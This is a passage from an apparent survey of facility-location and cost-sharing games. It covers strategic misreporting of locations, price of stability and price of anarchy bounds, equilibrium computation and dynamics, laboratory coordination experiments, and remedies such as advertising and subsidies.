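A public authority may choose the site itself but rely on clients to report where they live. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (Gruszecki and Anshelevich, April 2026) studies an authority that opens one facility, such as a post office, at a site from a given list. The authority picks the site with the lowest total distance to the reported locations. Of the n clients, k may lie to bring the facility closer to themselves, and the rest always tell the truth. The agents are the k strategic clients, but the social cost is the total of all n clients' true distances to the facility. The distances obey the triangle inequality.

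A single false report can change the outcome. Suppose ten clients live along a road with possible facility sites at kilometres 0 and 6. Four clients are strategic, with three living at kilometre 0 and one at kilometre 3.1. The other six are truthful and live at kilometre 4.

| Site | True total distance | Total if the client at km 3.1 reports km 6 |
|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 27.1 | 30 |
| km 6 | 32.9 | 30 |

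If the rule breaks ties in favour of kilometre 6, the lie moves the facility there and saves the liar 0.2 km. The three clients at kilometre 0 cannot prevent this by lying, because no false report favours their site more than their true location does. The facility therefore opens at kilometre 6 in every equilibrium, and the price of stability is 32.9/27.1, or about 1.21. The ratio approaches (n + 1)/(n − 1), which is 1.22 for ten clients, as the liar's home approaches kilometre 3.

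Gruszecki and Anshelevich prove that an equilibrium always exists and that the price of stability is at most (n + 2)/(n − 2), which is close to 1 for any large group of clients, even if all of them may lie. To find a good equilibrium, they start from the optimal site O and let all k strategic clients report that they live there. If one of them can gain by reporting a different location, the site moves, and all k then report the new site. The process never returns to an earlier site, and it ends at one whose cost is close to optimal.

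The price of anarchy depends on the number of liars. It is at most

(n + 2k)/(n − 2k)

if fewer than half of the clients may lie. Let W be the site chosen in an equilibrium and d its distance from O. A client's report can favour W over O by at most d, so all k lies together can hide a disadvantage of at most kd. The truthful clients' total distance is therefore at most kd higher for W than for O. The strategic clients' true total is also at most kd higher, by the triangle inequality, so W costs at most 2kd more than O. Finally, each client's distances to W and O add up to at least d, which means that nd is at most the sum of the two sites' costs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

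| Of 100 clients, those who may lie | Price of stability at most | Price of anarchy at most | Strong equilibria on a line cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.04 times the optimum |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 1.22 times |
| 25 | 1.02 | 3.00 | 1.67 times |
| 40 | 1.02 | 9.00 | 2.33 times |

The gap between the two prices comes from poor coordination. All k strategic clients may report living at a site that none of them likes, because none of them can change the result alone. When everyone lives on a line, there is always a strong equilibrium, meaning one where no group of clients can gain by changing their reports together. The cost of a strong equilibrium on a line is at most (n + k)/(n − k) times the optimum when k is at most n/2. For arbitrary distances, strong equilibria may not exist.

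An authority could instead use a rule under which nobody gains by lying. But for arbitrary distances, every such deterministic rule can lead to a cost of order n times the optimum, and even on a line the worst case is at least 3 times the optimum. With 100 clients, of whom at most 25 may lie, the simple rule guarantees a factor of 3 for any distances, although some clients will lie. Gruszecki and Anshelevich also show that no other deterministic rule that treats clients alike and responds sensibly to their reports can have a much lower price of anarchy.

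### What each ratio counts

In the first four rows of the table, n is the number of firms. In the last row, n is the number of clients, k of whom may lie in their reports. In the two-stage rows, k is the number of firms.

| Game | What the total counts | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that choose sites, then prices | profits plus customers' gains | 1 | at most 2 |
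| Two firms on Hotelling's line | customers' travel | 2 | 2 |
| Many firms on a network | customers' travel | tends to 1 | upper bound tends to 2 |
| Customers with random standards | customers who buy | at most (2n − 1)/n | (2n − 1)/n |
| Two stages, spending divisible | spending within reach of a firm | between 2 − 1/k and 2 | between 2 − 1/k and 2 |
| Two stages, spending indivisible | spending within reach of a firm | between 2 − 1/k and 2 | 2 |
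| Bakers and millers | bakers with a miller | 1 + (min(L, M) − 1)/M | number of bakers |
| Mall effect | travel divided by number of shops | 1 | at most 225/64 |
| Misreported locations | all clients' true distances | at most (n + 2)/(n − 2) | at most (n + 2k)/(n − 2k) |

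## Whether agents reach the cheapest equilibrium: dynamics, computation and experiments

The price of stability compares the cheapest equilibrium with the optimum, so it measures the agents' actual loss only if they reach that equilibrium. An adviser could recommend that equilibrium to them, but would first have to find it.

### Finding a cheap equilibrium

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a cost-sharing game has an equilibrium that costs no more than a given amount. Their proof starts from an NP-hard matching problem. An agency has equal numbers of drivers, cooks and guides, and a list of trios (one of each) who are willing to work together. The problem is to decide whether the agency can divide all of its staff into trios from the list. In the corresponding facility game, each person is an agent and each listed trio is a facility that costs 3 to open.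 The trio's members can reach their facility at no cost, and nobody else can use it.

If the division is possible, the agents can open the facilities of the chosen trios and pay 1 each. Nobody leaves, because every other facility within an agent's reach is empty and would cost 3. If the division is impossible, every outcome has a facility with fewer than three users, so the total exceeds 1 per agent. A fast way to decide whether an equilibrium costs 1 per agent would therefore also solve the matching problem quickly. The construction also works for metric instances, where an agent pays 1 to reach the facility of a trio it belongs to and 3 to reach any other, and the threshold becomes 2 per agent.

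Finding any equilibrium can also be hard. Syrgkanis proved that this problem is PLS-complete in network design games. PLS is the class of problems in which the goal is to find a state that no single step can improve, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest of them. Whether finding an equilibrium is hard in facility games is open. Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm for agents who live on a line, but they know of no fast algorithm for general metric instances and no proof that the problem is hard.

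The agents can search for an equilibrium by making best responses, but this may take very long. Anshelevich and colleagues construct a network in which 3n agents simulate an n-digit binary counter. Each agent has two paths, one for 0 and one for 1. One third of the agents represent the digits, and the rest help them switch. If the agents make their best responses in a suitable order, the counter runs from 0 to 2^n − 1. With 90 agents, it advances more than a billion times. Hansen and Telelis found that in metric facility games, too, the number of best responses can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game.

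Such long sequences are possible only if the average saving is tiny, because each move lowers the potential Φ by the mover's saving and Φ can't fall below zero. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) uses a related fact, that no agent pays less than 1/n of the cost of the cheapest facility. Suppose 100 agents use ten facilities that cost 1 each, all connections are free, and an agent moves only if it saves at least 1% of its cost. Φ starts at no more than 29.3 and each move lowers it by at least 0.0001, so play stops after fewer than 300,000 moves, although there are 10^100 possible outcomes. The bound is weak if one facility is far cheaper than the others. The smoothed analysis therefore treats the facilities' costs as random, which makes an extremely cheap facility unlikely.

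Agents who ignore small savings may also stay at a better outcome. In the game with four successive defections, the first agent to leave saves slightly less than 1% of its cost. If it ignored savings that small, all four would stay at the optimum.

### Where play ends when it does not start at the optimum

If agents start at the optimum and make improving moves, they end at an equilibrium that costs at most H(n) times as much as the optimum. But agents who could start there would already have solved most of the coordination problem. It is more natural to start with no agents and have them arrive one at a time, each making its best choice given who is already there.

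In the game with four agents at u, where the price of anarchy is 4, this process leads to the optimum. The first agent opens a facility at home for 12 instead of paying 21 at v, and the others join it. But if a facility at v costs only 0.1 to open and lies 11.8 away, the first agent pays 11.9 at v instead of 12 at home, and the other three follow. They pay 47.3 in total, almost four times the optimum of 12, and none of them would save by returning home alone. The optimum is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. With n agents, the ratio approaches n as the distance approaches 12. In metric facility games, sequential arrival therefore guarantees no better ratio than the price of anarchy.

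Having agents arrive one at a time helps far more in undirected multicast games, because agents there also share travel costs. A second agent pays only half the cost of a road that the first already uses. More generally, a newcomer can go to the nearest connected agent and follow its path from there, paying less for that path than the other agent did. In *Non-Cooperative Multicast and Facility Location Games*, Chekuri, Chuzhoy and colleagues (2006) let agents arrive one at a time and then make best responses until nobody can gain. They prove that the resulting equilibrium costs at most of order √n · (log n)² times the optimum, compared with n for the worst equilibrium. A later analysis lowered the bound to order (log n)³ and gave instances where the ratio is of order log n. These bounds hold for every order of arrival, but they are higher than the bound of order log n / log log n on the price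 of stability.

#### Play with occasional mistakes

Real agents sometimes fail to choose their best option. Blume's logit response is a standard model of such mistakes. One randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its choice and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(−cost/τ), where τ measures the noise. When τ is small, the agent nearly always picks the lowest-cost option. In the long run, the fraction of time the agents spend at each outcome s is proportional to e^(−Φ(s)/τ), where Φ is the potential. As τ approaches zero, they therefore spend nearly all their time at the outcomes with the lowest potential.

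These outcomes may not include the cheapest equilibrium. In an earlier example, two agents can share a facility that costs 10, and each can instead use a private one that costs 6. With τ = 1, an agent whose partner is using the shared facility also chooses it 73% of the time, but the two are rarely there together.

| Outcome | Social cost | Φ | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| both private | 12 | 12 | 92.0% |
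| both share | 10 | 15 | 4.6% |
| one shares, the other is private | 16 | 16 | 3.4% |

The loss can be much larger in metric facility games, where the outcome with the lowest potential can cost almost H(n) times as much as a stable optimum, as in the game with a distant facility on a line. So the constant bound on the price of stability does not apply to the outcomes agents reach when they play with slight noise.

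Kawase and Makino (2011), in *Nash Equilibria with Minimum Potential in Undirected Broadcast Games*, study the same problem in broadcast games and show that the outcome with the lowest potential costs at most of order √(log n) times the optimum. The price of stability in broadcast games is bounded by a constant, but in some of them this ratio grows without bound as n increases. For large n, noisy play can therefore end at an equilibrium that costs far more than the best one.

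If several agents may live at each node, the exact worst case grows like the logarithm of the number of nodes. The proof of the upper bound starts with a route through all the nodes that costs at most twice the optimum, and pairs up successive nodes along it. In each pair, the outgoing link with fewer users costs at most four times the distance between the two nodes, since otherwise redirecting the traffic of one node through the other would lower Φ. These links, which belong to half the nodes, therefore cost at most eight times the optimum in total. Repeating the argument for the remaining nodes adds at most eight times the optimum in each round, and each round halves the number of nodes left.

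### What people do in the laboratory

There are few laboratory experiments on cost sharing, and most use small transport games, some of which are equivalent to facility games. In *Cost-sharing in Directed Networks*, Liu, Mak and Rapoport had groups of ten people choose between a private car, a carpool and a shuttle in each of 50 rounds. Everyone travelled from the same origin, and after each round everyone saw how many had chosen each option.

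| Option | Own cost | Shared cost | Cost to each if all ten choose it | Φ if all ten choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| private car | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| carpool | 10 | 70 | 17 | 305 |
| shuttle | 0 | 150 | 15 | 439 |

All three unanimous choices are equilibria. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 4/3. The lowest potential belongs to the most expensive equilibrium, so the model of noisy play predicts that everyone will drive. Five of the ten groups ended with nearly everyone on the shuttle, and the other five with nearly everyone driving. If every group had settled completely, the average cost would have been 17.5, or 1.17 times the optimum, halfway between the two prices. (The results cover ten groups in each version of the game, although the description of the experiment mentions only 100 participants, enough for five.)

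First-round choices looked random and did not predict where a group would end up. A lone passenger pays 150 for the shuttle, which is cheaper than driving only when at least eight people use it. The carpool was a cheaper first step, at 80 for a lone passenger, and three of the five successful groups used it heavily in the early rounds. The successful groups also had more participants who chose a shared option when driving would have been cheaper for them at the time. Liu and colleagues call this strategic teaching. Participants did it in 38% of the cases where they could have, compared with 14% in the groups that ended up driving. Teaching raised the teacher's costs and usually failed to make a shared option the best response in the next round. It may not have caused the success, since people may also persist longer when others respond.

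In a second version, each participant's cost of driving was a random number between 16 and 24 that only they knew. Nine of the ten groups ended with most people driving, and the tenth never settled. The best equilibrium was still for everyone to take the shuttle.

Rapoport, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *When a Few Undermine the Whole*, tested a game that resembles the one with successive defections and in which even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Ten travellers can share a van or take individual taxis, which cost them 93, 43, 26, 18, 13, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 respectively. In one condition the van costs 120, and it is optimal for all ten to share it. But the five travellers with the cheapest taxis would leave, and then the others would too, so in the only equilibrium all ten take taxis, at a total cost of 221. In the other condition the van costs 60, and in the only equilibrium the five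 travellers with the most expensive taxis share it while the others take taxis, at a total cost of 88.

| Cost of the van | Equilibrium / optimum | Observed cost / optimum | Average number in the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 5.36 |

Ten groups of ten played each condition for 80 rounds, with taxi costs randomly reassigned in every round. Each participant would therefore have gained over the session if everyone had always taken the van. With the van at 120, this would have cut the average cost per round from 22.9 to 12. No group managed this, and play was close to the equilibrium from the early rounds. In a game with a single equilibrium, the price of stability predicted the actual loss to within about 4%.

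The two experiments suggest that people reliably abandon an unstable optimum but only sometimes reach a stable one. In the van game, however, the traveller with the cheapest taxi could cut their cost from 12 to 3 by leaving the optimum. Neither experiment shows whether people would also leave to save 1%, as they would have to in the worst-case instances.

Other studies help explain when groups reach the efficient equilibrium. In *A network ridesharing experiment with sequential choice of transportation mode*, participants who saw only some of the earlier choices in a round might still coordinate efficiently, but they took longer and paid more when they saw fewer. Han, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination Behaviors in Directed Transportation Networks*, found that groups moved to the efficient equilibrium more often when information was clear and more people started on public transport,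 and less easily when the barrier between the two equilibria was higher. In their experiment, the private route became congested as more people used it, which does not happen in the facility game.

Adding an option can also disrupt coordination. Mark, Seale and colleagues (2017), in *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, report that nine of ten sessions reached the best equilibrium in a basic network. After the experimenters added a link, many participants switched to a new route and individual costs rose by 37% on average. In games without an equilibrium, play may not settle at all. Carrillo and Gaduh, in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, had six players form links that required both sides' consent. Play tended to converge to a stable network if one existed and did not converge otherwise.

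### Advertising a better outcome

If the optimum is stable but the agents are at a worse equilibrium, persuading only some of them to move may be enough to reach a better one. In a 2009 model by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, summarised by Apt and Schäfer, an authority advertises a plan and each agent follows it with probability α. The other agents respond to the followers in their own interest, and then all agents make best responses until they reach an equilibrium. In cost-sharing games, the expected cost is at most of order (log n)/α times the optimum.

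The number of followers needed varies between games. When four agents are stuck at v, one follower returning to u is enough, because the others then gain by joining. If each agent follows the advice with probability 1/4, the chance of at least one follower is 68%. In the shuttle game, if all ten people are driving, seven must follow the advice before an eighth gains by joining.

| Probability that a person follows the advice | Chance that everyone ends up on the shuttle |
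|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 88% |

If there are six followers or fewer, they pay at least 25 each and go back to driving.

### Making the optimum stable

Advertising cannot keep agents at an unstable optimum, because some of them gain by leaving, but a subsidy can. In the game with four successive defections, a subsidy of 0.01 is enough, because it lowers the shared facility's cost to 1. Augustine and co-authors showed that in broadcast games a subsidy of 1/e, or about 37%, of the cost of the optimal network is always enough to make that network stable, and that some networks need this much.

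Concern for others could have the same effect. The selfishness level measures how much concern is needed, as the share α of the social cost that each agent bears on top of its own cost. If each agent chooses a single facility and connections are free, Apt and Schäfer prove that the level is at most ½ · c_max/c_min − 1, where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest opening costs, or zero if this is negative. An agent who shares a facility pays at most c_max/2. If it opens another, it pays at least c_min and raises the social cost by the same amount. It therefore saves at most c_max/2 − c_min, and dividing this by c_min gives the bound. When no facility costs more than twice as much as the cheapest, the optimum is stable even if agents are selfish.

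The bound does not depend on the number of agents. Like the selfishness level, the subsidy needed does not track the price of stability. Suppose two agents can share a facility that costs 11, and agent 2 also has a private one that costs 0.1. Sharing is optimal, but agent 2 leaves for its private facility, and the only equilibrium costs 11.1. A subsidy that kept agent 2 at the shared facility would have to cut its share of the cost from 5.5 to 0.1.

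| Game | Price of stability | Subsidy needed, as a share of the optimum's cost | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successive defections | 2.06 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Ten travellers, van at 120 | 1.84 | 75% | 3 |
| Ten travellers, van at 60 | 1.47 | 50% | 1 |
| Two agents, shared facility at 11, private ones at 10 and 5 | 1.36 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Two agents, shared facility at 11, one private facility at 0.1 | 1.01 | 98% | 54 |

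In the last game, the authority would spend 10.8 to save 0.1, so it would do better to leave the agents alone. In the first, it can remove a loss of more than 100% at almost no cost. The price of stability measures how much a remedy could save, and the other two columns show how difficult that saving is to achieve.

A moderate concern for others also lowers the general bound, but slowly. Elias and co-authors proved that the price of stability is at most (H(n) + α)/(1 + α). The proof applies the usual potential argument to Φ(s) + α · c(s). When an agent moves, this function changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost, including its concern for the social cost. For 100 agents, the bound falls from 5.19 to 4.81 at α = 0.1 and to 3.09 at α = 1.

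The van experiment offers a little evidence on how much people care about others. When the van cost 60, some participants with cheap taxis kept taking the van throughout the session, although this cost them money. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that these participants disliked being much better off than the others. In the second half of the session the van carried 5.5 passengers on average, only half a passenger more than predicted for selfish players.
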